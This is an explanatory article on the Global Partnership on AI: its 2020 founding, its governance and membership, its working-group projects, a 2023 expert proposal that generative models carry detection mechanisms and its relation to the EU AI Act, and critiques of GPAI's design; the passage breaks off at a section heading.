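# The Global Partnership on AI: working groups, summits and the 2024 merger with the OECD

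## How GPAI was founded, organised and run

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI, pronounced "gee-pay") is an international initiative in which governments and outside experts work together on the responsible use of AI. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched it on 15 June 2020, on a proposal from Canada and France. For its first four years, volunteer experts from universities, companies, trade unions and civil society ran applied projects in four working groups, and ministers met once a year to discuss the results. In July 2024 GPAI merged with the AI policy work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly high-income countries, and kept its name. (The same four letters are also shorthand for "general-purpose AI", an unrelated term.)

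### From panel to partnership

Canada held the presidency of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, in 2018. On 7 June, shortly before the leaders' summit, the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) called for an "international study group" on AI. The two countries wanted the group to include government experts, scientists, companies and civil society, and to work independently with a small permanent staff. By December the study group had become the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, and Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced its mandate at a G7 conference. WIRED reported that the panel was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that helped establish a scientific consensus on global warming. Under the mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the AI panel would write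 reports and assessments at its members' request and "guide AI policy development".

Canada and France settled most of the structure in May 2019. In the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019), they announced a steering committee, a secretariat, working groups and a yearly plenary of experts, all of which GPAI later kept. Under the French government's draft fact sheet, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, participating countries were also to "commit to consider and advance" the panel's conclusions, but GPAI's later rules contain no such commitment. Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, New Zealand and the EU had by then expressed interest. The United States was the only G7 country that had not.

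Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, told WIRED in January 2020 that the group might be "too heavy-handed" and hold back AI development. She also objected that it looked likely to duplicate the work of the OECD, which already had a network of AI experts and a set of AI principles that the US had endorsed. Cédric O, France's digital minister, replied that democracies needed common rules to stop Chinese methods of population control from spreading. Parker's first objection is hard to take at face value, since the group's advice would not be binding. Her second was stronger, and Canada and France were already responding to it by saying that the partnership would complement the OECD's work and be partly supported by the OECD.

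The panel had a new name by 26 August 2019, when G7 leaders met at Biarritz under the French presidency. In the *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), they "acknowledge[d]" an initiative called the Global Partnership on AI. Andrew Wyckoff, in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), attributes the change to US membership, saying the Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel. But the United States joined nine months after Biarritz, so the order of events cannot be quite as he describes. He also places the Canadian and French presidencies a year too early. American pressure during the negotiations could still explain the new name, but Canada and France gave no reason for it in their launch announcements.

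In October 2019 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced that centres in Paris and Montréal would support the partnership and that the OECD would host its secretariat, according to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. Wyckoff writes that the United States favoured the OECD as host and suggested basing the partnership on the OECD's principles. He says the United States eventually joined to shape the new body from inside and to build a coalition that would isolate China.

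The public record supports the part about China. An op-ed of 27 May 2020, excerpted by the White House in *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), based the case for joining on the Chinese Communist Party's reported use of AI to punish critics and sort citizens during the pandemic. The next day the G7's science and technology ministers, by then under a US presidency, issued a declaration on COVID-19 in which they agreed to launch GPAI (G7 (2020)). Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press in *US Joins International AI Panel* that changes to the group's scope had persuaded Washington to join. He said American negotiators had made clear that "it would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body".

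GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) reflect that concession. The mission repeats much of the 2018 panel's wording, including the aim to "support and guide the responsible adoption" of AI, but omits the aim of guiding policy development. GPAI's projects could "help inform" members' policy-making, but it was to focus on applying AI and putting agreed principles into practice, "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". It was also to stay out of national defence.

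GPAI's agreed principles came from the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI, a non-binding standard. It sets out five principles for those who build and use AI: inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. It also makes five recommendations to governments, on research funding, digital infrastructure, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international co-operation. The founders committed to these values in the UK Government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and every later applicant had to endorse them. A country that did not formally adhere to the OECD Recommendation could instead endorse an annex to GPAI's own rules that reproduces the principles and recommendations verbatim.

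### Who decided what

The Council, where every member government had a seat, held final authority. Under the rules ministers revised in November 2022, it met once a year at ministerial level and three times a year at working level, as the Executive Council. Ministers admitted new members, approved the themes for the coming year and authorised new centres of expertise. Officials in the Executive Council did most of the rest, including appointing experts, opening and closing working groups, and approving projects. A proposal passed unless a member objected, in which case it usually needed a two-thirds majority. Three governments shared the chair in staggered one-year terms as incoming, lead and outgoing chair, and the lead chair normally hosted the annual summit.

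Until the 2022 revision, the Steering Committee had five government and six non-government seats, as set out in GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021). ActuIA listed the first elected governments as Canada, France, Italy, Japan and the United States. The non-government seats went to the experts' own chair and one representative each from science, industry, civil society, trade unions and international organisations. The revision gave each side six seats and reserved one government seat for an emerging or developing country. Contested decisions needed a two-thirds majority, so neither side could win a vote of the full committee alone.

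The same revision moved some of the Steering Committee's work to the Executive Council, where no expert had a vote. In 2021 the committee assessed applicants for membership and established working groups. From November 2022 the council did both, and the committee gave its views on applicants and made proposals about the groups.

All the experts belonged to the Multistakeholder Experts Group, which had 100 to 150 members in 2021. They served three-year terms as individuals, not as delegates of a country or employer, and worked unpaid for about six to eight hours a month. Governments picked the first cohort, and GPAI did not admit self-nominated experts until 2021, when it took fifteen. The experts elected a chair each year. The first was Joanna Shields, a former British minister for internet safety.

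GPAI had two separate sets of staff, and much of the later argument about its design turns on the split between them. The Secretariat, at the OECD in Paris, served the governing bodies: it prepared meetings, drafted papers and handled membership applications. Its coordinating role did not extend to the "technical or substantive aspects" of the experts' work. The experts got their support from two centres of expertise, which Canada and France had set up, and GPAI divided the four working groups evenly between them:

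- The Montréal centre, CEIMIA, ran the groups on responsible AI and on data governance. A subgroup on AI and the pandemic belonged to the first, and the Montréal centre also looked after the experts' plenary.
- The Paris centre, at Inria, the French national institute for digital science, ran the groups on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation.

In December 2023, Japan proposed a third centre, in Tokyo (ITU Association of Japan, *GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center*, 2025). The OECD was a permanent observer, entitled to attend and contribute to meetings, but GPAI was not legally part of the OECD, and every GPAI publication had to carry a disclaimer saying so.

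### How a proposal became a report

In 2023, under the revised Terms of Reference, an expert's idea for a study in a working group such as data governance had to fit the year's themes. The experts suggested themes, the incoming chair worked them into a proposal, the Executive Council settled the text and ministers approved it.

The expert first had to persuade the working group, which decided by a two-thirds majority and sent its project proposals to the Steering Committee once a year. The committee combined the proposals from all four groups into a single work plan. It could change a project only after consulting the group that had proposed it. The plan then went to the Executive Council. Approving the plan meant approving the projects in it, so this was the point at which governments could refuse a study outright.

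Once the project was approved, the working group named at least three of its experts to lead it. The centre in Montréal arranged meetings, hired outside researchers and received any contributions. The Executive Council could also assign a project to a national AI institute in another member country. If an outside partner was to provide money or other significant support, the centre had to notify governments in advance, and any single member could stop the collaboration by objecting.

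The group sent a working draft or a progress report to the Steering Committee and the Executive Council for comment. Governments had no vote on the final text. All the project leads had to approve it, and the report had to name every expert who had approved it. The group's experts alone were responsible for the report. The full Multistakeholder Experts Group reviewed it before it went to the Council, and an annual report then summarised the output of all four groups. Ministers would "welcome" and discuss the work, and could issue recommendations based on it "when appropriate".

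Governments controlled which questions GPAI took up, while experts decided how to answer them. This protected the experts' independence fairly well, but it also meant that a report could pass through every stage without any government agreeing with its findings or promising to act on them.

### The first three summits

Each yearly cycle ended in a summit that brought together the ministers' meeting and the experts' plenary. Canada hosted the first online on 3 and 4 December 2020, and its innovation minister, Navdeep Bains, chaired the Council. According to GPAI, more than 200 experts reviewed the working groups' first months and commented on their plans. Canadian Manufacturing's *Canada concludes plenary of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* reports 14 ministerial-level participants from nine countries. Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain joined GPAI on the second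 day, according to the Polish government's *Poland joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, became an observer that month.

François-Philippe Champagne, Bains's successor, handed the chair to Cédric O at the Paris summit on 11 and 12 November 2021. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne attends the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Paris Summit* (2021) lists representatives of 18 countries and the EU, the whole membership at the time. The Canadian government described the year's projects as preliminary, though the responsible AI group had already presented a draft roadmap on climate change at the COP26 UN climate conference. The main decisions in Paris were about membership, and six countries, including Israel, were admitted. Four other candidates were not, "at least for the moment", Al-Monitor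 reported in *Israel joins international artificial intelligence group* (2021).

GPAI held its third summit in Tokyo on 21 and 22 November 2022. Japan took over the chair for a year, and its parliamentary vice-minister Kunimitsu presided over the ministerial meeting, which all 25 members attended. Members adopted GPAI's first ministers' declaration, according to *Results of GPAI Summit 2022* (2022), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. In the text, which GPAI published, ministers reaffirmed the OECD AI Principles, opposed "unlawful and irresponsible use" of AI and welcomed four new members. The revised Terms of Reference, approved on the second day, probably affected how GPAI worked more than the declaration did. India became the next chair.

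The Council's ministers met in New Delhi on 13 December 2023, the date on GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), and in Belgrade on 4 December 2024 (GPAI, 2025).

### Members and absentees

GPAI nearly doubled in two and a half years:

| Date | New members | Total |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States, European Union | 15 |
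| December 2020 | Brazil, Netherlands, Poland, Spain | 19 |
| November 2021 | Belgium, Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Israel, Sweden | 25 |
| November 2022 | Argentina, Senegal, Serbia, Türkiye | 29 |

Al-Monitor counted five newcomers in Paris, but the membership list in the OECD's *The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI)* has six.

Even as it grew, the partnership was not strictly global. Senegal was the only African member. At the end of 2022, 16 of the OECD's 38 countries, including Norway and Switzerland, were still not members. China was the largest absentee. The Quint noted its absence at the launch and reported that observers saw the coalition partly as a counterweight to Chinese influence.

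The entry conditions favoured like-minded states. Applicants had to accept the OECD's values, including respect for democratic values and human rights, and governments then judged how actively each applicant promoted responsible AI grounded in human rights at home and abroad. Ministers could also expel, by a two-thirds vote, a member that no longer acted consistently with those values. Renaud Vedel, who coordinated France's AI strategy, told Al-Monitor that GPAI's members were countries with advanced AI that believed in the OECD's values of equality and democracy. Given the terms on which Kratsios had defended US entry, admitting China would probably have removed one of the main US reasons for belonging.

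## The case for GPAI: what its working groups produced and who used it

GPAI's experts thought the world already had enough AI principles. In their *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*, written ahead of the Tokyo summit in 2022, they counted more than 600 proposals, strategies and guidelines from governments, companies and professional bodies. These texts largely agreed on ideas such as transparency, fairness and privacy, but their advice on applying them varied widely. The experts saw GPAI's job as turning principles that governments had already accepted into research and tools that people could use. Joanna Shields, the experts' outgoing chair, wrote in the foreword that the projects had produced "useful, practical tools" and urged governments to act on the research.

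This is a reasonable case, and one way to test it is to look for users, since a practical tool ought to have them. The experts defined impact as what a project had delivered, together with its contribution to GPAI's priorities and to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. By that definition, a report that nobody read could still have had an impact. A more useful test is whether a group only published its work, a named partner tried it out, or a government used it in a law or policy.

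The *Activity Report* of CEIMIA, the Montréal centre, lists 28 projects and 50 deliverables up to March 2024, and classes 34 of the deliverables as "real-world, applied". CEIMIA had put more than C$3.5 million of seed money into the work and attracted more than C$7.7 million from elsewhere. These totals mix GPAI's projects with the centre's own. The outside funding is some evidence of the work's value, because those funders could have spent the money on other things, but they may have judged the work promising before anyone had used the results.

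### Tools for small firms

The innovation and commercialisation group, which the Paris centre at Inria supported, came closest to the defenders' description of GPAI. Its 42 experts observed that small firms, non-profits and publicly funded institutions typically employ about 80% of a country's workforce but often lack the skills, data and computing infrastructure to adopt AI. The group therefore built a web portal for these organisations, with technical help from AI Singapore, a national AI programme.

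A firm using the portal could read how similar businesses had used AI, measure its own readiness on an index, and search for a supplier. A second index rated suppliers, partly on ethics and governance, and the portal was to list only those that scored well enough. The supplier index is a good example of what the experts meant by putting principles into practice, because a supplier with poor governance would lose access to customers.

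France, Germany, Poland and Singapore field-tested the portal. Their tests are the best evidence of piloting in the annual report. The experts do not say how many firms took part or whether any of them went on to adopt AI. They list higher adoption only as a "potential long-term" outcome.

The group's work on intellectual property was at an earlier stage. It published a primer for start-ups and then studied why companies seldom share data for training AI. Software developers and authors can use standard open-source and Creative Commons licences, but the group found no widely adopted equivalent for data or trained models. It began interviewing specialists in 2022 and planned to recommend how to develop such agreements.

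### Interviews and principles for the workplace

The future of work group's main project examined what happened when employers introduced AI. Experts and the students they mentored interviewed people about real workplace systems, using a questionnaire with sections on training and bias. Over three years they collected 140 cases in more than 15 countries. One aim was to see how national culture affected the way firms brought in AI.

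The experts wrote that having GPAI's own members gather the cases "ensures neutrality and trustworthiness". That seems too strong. The 140 cases are spread over every sector and more than 15 countries, so they can illustrate what employers do with AI but cannot show how common any practice is. The experts also do not explain how they chose the workplaces, and the project's entry in the annual report gives the number of cases but not what the interviewers learned. The catalogue could still be valuable to other researchers, and the group planned to publish more of it on a website where workers could try out AI applications. Students in India had built a first version of the site.

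The group's other large project produced ten principles for fair work with AI, drawn up in "tripartite consultation", which normally means consultation among governments, employers and unions. They interpret the OECD AI Principles for working conditions and include guaranteeing fair work, striving for equity, improving safety and creating future-proof jobs. The annual report carelessly repeats the interview project's objectives, word for word, as the objectives of this project.

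GPAI was set up to apply principles, but the group wrote ten more. It included a process for implementing each one and had a sensible plan for testing them. It would score organisations against the principles using the method of Fairwork, a research project that rates companies on their treatment of workers, and would study one organisation in depth as it adopted them. At the end of 2022, the group had published the principles but had yet to take either step.

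### Data justice, data trusts and privacy technology

The data governance group had 43 members from 22 countries. Its largest study was on "data justice", which the experts define as fairness in how collecting and using data makes groups of people visible, represents them and gives them power. The experts considered what communities might be owed collectively, whereas ordinary privacy law mostly protects individuals.

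To answer this, the group worked with 12 partner organisations from low- and middle-income countries in Latin America, Asia, Africa and Oceania. Each consulted people locally and wrote a report. The experts called them "Policy Pilot Partners", although they did not pilot any policies. The group used these reports and a literature review to produce guides for policymakers, developers and affected communities, and later a ten-page policy brief. The breadth of the consultation is a point in GPAI's favour, since low- and middle-income countries held few seats on its Council.

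A related project looked at data trusts, arrangements in which a trustee manages data on behalf of the people who provide it. The group reviewed existing trusts and the laws that support them, then explored three possible climate-related uses: cycling in London, small farms in India and migration in Peru. It then turned to climate migration around Lake Chad, where it planned to work with local organisations. The United Kingdom contributed C$3.3 million to the work on data justice and data trusts, according to CEIMIA.

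The group came closest to a working demonstration with privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations analyse sensitive data without exposing the underlying records. It chose two uses, pandemic planning and sustainable transport, and Singapore agreed to support the trials. CEIMIA puts Singapore's contribution at C$1.5 million and reports that an "introductory technical demonstration" had been delivered by March 2024. In 2022, before the main demonstration phase had begun, the experts listed the Singapore partnership as "government adoption". Singapore's agreement to support the trials is evidence of a pilot, but not yet of a change in how its government handled data.

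In their entries on these projects, the experts name no law or policy that resulted. It would be harsh to make much of this, because the report dates from 2022, when GPAI was two years old and several projects had just finished their first phase. The experts planned an "awareness campaign" for early 2023 to discuss with member governments how to implement the data justice recommendations, and they were asking governments to choose projects to adopt.

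### Climate and social media

The responsible AI group was larger, with 64 experts from 25 countries. After its 2021 climate roadmap, it worked with the OECD on a report on measuring the environmental effects of AI computing. It also wrote a guide for the electricity sector, the first of four on using AI in the shift to net-zero emissions. The United Kingdom committed C$2.1 million over three years for a database to support that shift, CEIMIA reports, and the city of Toulouse agreed to a project on sustainable transport.

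The group started its social media project to find out whether the systems that recommend posts and videos gradually move users towards harmful material. Outsiders struggle to answer this because only the companies have the data. The experts proposed that outside researchers, governments and citizens' groups design suitable studies with a company's engineers, and that the company then report the effects publicly without giving away personal data or its own intellectual property. They started with terrorist and violent extremist content because two international bodies were already working on it: the Christchurch Call, which brings together governments and technology companies, and the industry-funded Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism.

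According to the annual report, the project "successfully pushed" for pilots in both bodies. Alistair Knott, a professor of AI in New Zealand who co-led the project, had direct contact with both. His profile on the OECD's AI site, *Alistair Knott*, lists work for the Call's group on algorithms and for working groups at the Forum. But the experts wrote that they would "continue to advocate" for the studies, so the companies had evidently not agreed to everything the project wanted.

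### The detection proposal

The same project soon took up generative AI, and that work is the basis for the strongest claim that GPAI changed a law. In July 2023, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023), in *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms*, proposed a legal rule that developers could release a new, state-of-the-art model only after demonstrating a reliable way to detect what it produces. Anyone could then submit a text or an image to a free tool and learn whether the model had made all or part of it. The paper's 16 authors included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI.

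They put the burden on developers because a detector that has only the finished text to go on will become less accurate as models improve and their output looks more like human work. A developer can intervene earlier. *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023), the journal version published that October, described two main ways of doing so. The developer can plant a watermark, a hidden pattern that a detector recognises, or keep a private log of everything the model generates and compare suspect texts with it, much as universities check essays for plagiarism. Rewording a text can destroy a watermark, but logging seemed to withstand rewording better. The rule would cover the relatively few underlying models meant for public use, and the many products built on them would not need their own detectors.

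Knott and colleagues cited GPT-2 as a precedent. OpenAI released this language model in stages during 2019 while it and outside partners studied the risks. In those tests, classifiers identified the model's output with about 95% accuracy on texts of around 200 words, but accuracy fell as low as 74% on versions of the model tailored to a particular subject. The precedent therefore both supports and weakens their case, because a teacher could hardly accuse a student based on a detector that is wrong a quarter of the time. Knott and colleagues left the acceptable error rate to whoever would interpret the law.

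They also admitted that the rule would be harder to enforce on open-source models, which anyone can copy and modify. According to Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints*, watermarking can realistically catch most content from popular models but will be of limited use where the stakes are high. The proposal, too, seems likely to help against casual deception but do much less against a determined propagandist.

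### Did the proposal shape the EU AI Act?

The group's claims of influence grew with time. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) wrote in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* that their proposal, "along with some allied efforts", had been "influential in shaping" new rules in the EU and the United States. In a January 2025 post on the OECD's AI site, *If reliable AI content detection tools become available, should we use them?*, members of the group wrote that their argument "was incorporated into the EU's AI Act" and did not mention the allied efforts.

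The claim about the United States is modest. Bengio and Russell gave evidence at a 2023 Senate hearing, where much of the discussion was about identifying AI content. That October, President Biden signed an executive order asking officials for a report and guidance on labelling and detecting such content. The order placed no legal obligation on companies, as Knott and colleagues acknowledge, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

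The European part matters more, because the AI Act is binding. Its Article 50(2) has an obvious resemblance to the proposal, but the two differ in important ways:

| | GPAI experts' proposal (2023) | AI Act, Article 50(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of generative models meant for public use | Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text, with exceptions such as standard editing |
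| What they must do | Demonstrate a reliable detection tool | Mark output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable |
| Test before release | A condition of release | No specific requirement |
| Public access to the tool | Free for everyone | No specific requirement |
| Standard of reliability | Effective against current methods of evasion | Effective and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible" |

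Parts of the idea were circulating before GPAI's experts published anything, as Knott and colleagues set out in July 2023. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the Act included a requirement that people who share deepfakes disclose them. China adopted a rule in 2022 requiring providers to mark synthetic content. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had called for watermarking in its 2023 open letter on pausing AI development.

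The European Parliament had also acted first. Its committees agreed their version of the AI Act on 11 May 2023 (Drake and Peets, 2023, *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*), and the full Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June. One amendment called for generative models to "ensure transparency" about their content being machine-made.

The report by GPAI's experts came out a month after that amendment, so it cannot have inspired it. The experts can only have influenced the step from a general call for transparency to a specific duty to make content detectable. They asked for this step in July, urging EU legislators to explicitly mention a reliable detection mechanism that would be tested before release and open to the public. The final article requires detectability but includes neither the test nor the public tool.

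Recital 133, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, names logging among the techniques that providers might use. This is some evidence that Knott and colleagues influenced the Act, since they had been promoting logging when, by their own account, most attention went to watermarks. But they had taken the method from other researchers' published work, where the Act's drafters could also have found it.

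The claim would be much stronger with evidence from the negotiations in the second half of 2023, such as a negotiator's testimony, or a draft or briefing that cited the GPAI report when the word "detectable" first appeared. Someone could have carried the idea into the negotiations, since the EU and several of its member states belonged to GPAI. But the authors cite no such document or testimony, and rely on the likeness between the texts and their own word. It is plausible that they helped to sharpen the article, but they have not shown that their idea was "incorporated" into it.

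The EU has since moved closer to what they wanted. On 10 June 2026 it released a code of practice to help companies comply with the article (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). According to the law firm Freshfields, providers following the code make available a tool that detects content from their own systems. Another law firm, PLMJ, says the tool is generally free. Knott and colleagues had pointed out in October 2023 that users would not want to consult a separate detector for every model. The code offers an answer by including the option of a shared detector run by a group of companies.

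Signing is voluntary, however, and the code adds no obligations to those in the Act, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. It is too early to know whether the marking duty works, because it has applied to new systems only since 2 August 2026 and to older ones only since 2 December, under the timetable in Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

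Even if the authors influenced the Act, it is unclear how much credit GPAI deserves. Bengio and Russell could get a hearing from legislators without it, and the July report carried the usual disclaimer that it did not necessarily reflect the views of GPAI or its members. But GPAI had brought together the international team behind the proposal, and a CEIMIA staff member was one of the authors. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the defence of GPAI as a maker of practical tools, because it advised legislators on what the law should say. The United States had joined on the understanding that GPAI would not make policy.

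## The case against GPAI's design: control, money and mandate

Andrew Wyckoff thinks confusion over whether GPAI should advise on policy or build tools harmed it more than any other fault. In a September 2024 essay for Brookings, a Washington think tank, he also criticized who controlled the partnership and where its money came from. GPAI had just merged with the OECD, and Wyckoff offered its history as a warning to the United Nations, which was then considering its own AI bodies.

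When GPAI began, Wyckoff headed the OECD's Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation, which ran the organisation's AI policy work, so he could watch the Secretariat's troubles closely. But he also had a stake in the argument, because he oversaw the programme he presents as the better model, and the merger he welcomes put GPAI under his former employer's rules. His account of what other governments felt is the part that most needs support from people outside the OECD.

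### Wyckoff's argument

Wyckoff argues that Canada and France valued the OECD mainly for its legal and administrative convenience. They wanted an independent institution that they would lead, so they put the working groups under centres in Montréal and Paris. An AI institute in a third country, or even the OECD itself, had no clear way to contribute. Other members came to feel that the two founders were in control and that the work was not theirs.

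The same arrangement made GPAI hard to fund. Governments can pay an international organisation fairly easily, but Wyckoff says it is "nearly impossible" for them to give money to another government's centre. To attract members, GPAI had also let them expect contributions to be small, voluntary or in kind. Because funding was uncertain, staff turned over frequently and the partnership lost its early momentum. He thinks anyone founding a new international body should plan on at least US$5 million to US$7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

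Experts joined GPAI believing that its mandate was to recommend policies and take part in international policymaking. The United States and some large European countries insisted from the outset that officials should make policy in places such as the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should supply practical tools for carrying it out. Wyckoff writes that the experts grew frustrated and produced little of use.

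These faults would also reinforce one another, which makes his case stronger than any one of them would alone. A government that was not involved in a project has little reason to fund it and even less reason to act on advice it never requested.

### Who ran the work

The formal arrangements do not support the strongest version of the complaint about control. IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, describes the centres' role as "operational and administrative assistance", and member governments jointly approved the projects. The OECD also contributed experts to the working groups and co-wrote the report on the environmental effects of AI computing.

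Canadians and French people also didn't fill most of the leading posts. In late 2022, five of the eight working-group co-chairs came from elsewhere, according to the list in GPAI's experts' report. A Briton and a Slovenian led data governance, a German and an Indian led the future of work, and a Singaporean and a French colleague led innovation and commercialisation. Only the responsible AI group had one co-chair from Canada and one from France. Joanna Shields, the experts' first chair, was British, and her successor, Inma Martínez, was listed under Spain.

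The centres still had considerable practical influence, because they hired the researchers and organised much of the summit programme. CEIMIA organised nine sessions in Tokyo and seven in New Delhi. Canadian experts or organisations took an active part in 56% of the projects it supported, although only 14 Canadians had served as GPAI experts since the launch. That percentage includes projects outside GPAI and doesn't show who led them. But one of the centre's five strategic objectives was to showcase the AI sectors of Quebec and Canada, so a member government could reasonably wonder whether it put Canadian interests ahead of those of other members.

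The experts' 2022 report gives four examples of projects in which they had worked with members. British government departments were partners in three and a Singaporean agency in the fourth. The list was incomplete, since four governments had field-tested the portal for small firms. Even so, it suggests that a government other than the two founders could play a large part if it brought money or staff, and that few of the 25 members did. This fits Wyckoff's description of members who felt little ownership of the work, but it does not show that Canada and France had shut them out.

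Germany nominated Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, to GPAI's first cohort of experts. In *Going Nuclear?*, she and David Backovsky, a security researcher, object mainly to the Steering Committee's control. They say the committee selected projects "entirely opaquely", that even working group chairs had little discretion over resources, and that in some cases a handful of people received far more than their share of the money and of the speaking slots at the first two summits.

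If that is right, the mix of nationalities among the co-chairs is weaker evidence than it seems, because the co-chairs did not control the funding. Canada and France did not control the Steering Committee, so the complaint would also shift to a small group whose reasons nobody else could see. Giving more countries a centre would not have fixed that.

### What GPAI had to spend

The United Kingdom and Singapore between them committed C$6.9 million to projects at CEIMIA, so Wyckoff's claim that governments could hardly fund a foreign centre is too strong. It probably helped that CEIMIA is a non-profit organisation, whereas the Paris centre was part of a French public institute. But the money was for particular projects, not GPAI's general running costs, and other members gave CEIMIA much less.

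The Montréal centre's basic funding came from the Canadian and Quebec governments. Canada promised up to C$10 million over five years for CEIMIA and GPAI, and Quebec added C$5 million, according to Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada's *Les gouvernements du Canada et du Québec et la communauté internationale s'unissent* (2020). Quebec had set its share aside in March 2018, before the Canadian–French proposal, to create an international AI organisation in Montréal or attract one there. The federal government seems to have provided most of what it promised. Its *Grants and Contributions* database lists an agreement worth C$8.8 million, running from July 2020 to September 2025, with Montréal International, the agency that led the creation of CEIMIA.

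The Secretariat depended on the members. In a June 2024 paper for ministers, GPAI (2024) put their current contribution at €54,000, apparently per member per year. France paid for the centre at Inria. Leaving Inria aside, the known sums come to roughly this at the exchange rates of the period:

| Source of money | Amount | Rough value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Canada and Quebec, mainly for the Montréal centre | Up to C$15 million over five years | US$2.3 million |
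| Outside funders of the Montréal centre's projects | More than C$7.7 million up to March 2024 | US$1.5 million |
| Members' contributions to the Secretariat | €54,000 each, if all 29 paid | US$1.7 million |

The total is about US$5.5 million a year, which is already within Wyckoff's range. This estimate is generous, because the Canadian promise was a ceiling, some members may not have paid, and part of the project money went to work outside GPAI. A stricter estimate leaves out the project grants and assumes that the Paris centre, which ran the same number of groups, cost about as much as Montréal. That gives roughly US$6 million. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that GPAI as a whole was not obviously poorer than the body Wyckoff recommends.

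The Montréal centre had a five-year commitment from its own governments, but the agreement under which the OECD hosted the Secretariat ran only to December 2023, and members failed to negotiate a new one that year. The centre that one founder paid for therefore had the most secure funding, and the staff who served all the members had the least. This supports Wyckoff's complaint about control as well as his complaint about money.

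Wyckoff's point about staff turnover is harder to judge because he gives no numbers. CEIMIA had the same executive director, Sophie Fallaha, in 2022 and in 2024. He may have meant the Secretariat, where short-term funding would make departures more likely.

### Advice or tools

The dispute over GPAI's mandate is the best documented. The strongest evidence is in the experts' 2022 report, from two years before Wyckoff's essay. Shields wrote there that GPAI's role was to "set the standards for using this rapidly-developing technology", but the United States had joined on the understanding that this was not its role. Shields also wanted GPAI to help "inform and shape policies", and she asked governments to trust the experts, listen to them and let their expertise guide the partnership.

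The experts then made 12 recommendations to member governments, and several were plainly about policy. They asked members to consider a formal framework for regulating AI or, failing that, guidelines for industry. They also proposed that data protection law take account of the rights of groups as well as individuals, and that workers have a say in how employers adopt AI.

Above all, the experts made a more modest request, that each government consider which projects in the 2023 work plan it would like to "adopt" by joining a project's steering group or helping to put its results into use. They wrote that their connection with governments needed to be "reviewed and strengthened in practical and meaningful ways". That this was their first priority suggests they did not already have an audience in government.

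Backovsky and Bryson describe the same distance from the experts' side. They write that in most countries experts had no contact with the authorities that had nominated them. At the first two summits the experts sat as "overqualified passive members of an audience", though Japan improved matters in Tokyo. Between summits they chose their own problems and at first did not know what they were supposed to produce. Bryson and Backovsky contrast this with the usual practice elsewhere, where an organisation brings in experts briefly, asks them specific questions and writes up the result itself, because its own staff know what is politically achievable.

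They also write that people originally took the rule in GPAI's mandate against developing high-level norms or policy to mean only that GPAI could not issue binding policy, as the EU can. For at least three years, however, they say the Steering Committee read the rule as barring expert study of AI governance, broadly understood.

The committee cannot have applied that reading strictly, because the experts' proposals for 2023 included three on governance: studying how different countries regulate AI, testing a regulatory "sandbox" (a controlled setting for trying out new technology under supervision) and drafting legal principles for data that several parties create together. The committee may have relaxed its view by then, or it may have objected more to the word "governance" than to work on the subject. In either case, experts would have had to guess what was allowed.

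Wyckoff blames a misunderstanding between experts and governments, but governments had also sent conflicting signals. At the 2021 summit, President Macron invited the experts to "be a beacon" for political leaders, who would then decide on collective rules. This gave the experts some reason to think they were there to advise, but it is difficult to reconcile with the American position that GPAI should not be involved in policy at all.

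Backovsky and Bryson agree with Wyckoff about much of what was wrong with GPAI but propose a different remedy. Wyckoff wants a narrow, precise mandate, with policy left to established bodies. Backovsky and Bryson admire the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines technical and political functions, and think the United States was wrong to resist that combination in GPAI. GPAI's members never held to either model for long, so its history cannot show which works better.

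In September 2023 the two centres tried to narrow the gap by holding an "innovation workshop" in Montréal, where governments and experts drew up projects together. CEIMIA counted 19 GPAI experts and 59 government delegates from 18 countries. The workshop was a sensible response to the experts' appeal, but it came more than three years after GPAI's launch.

### The comparison with the OECD

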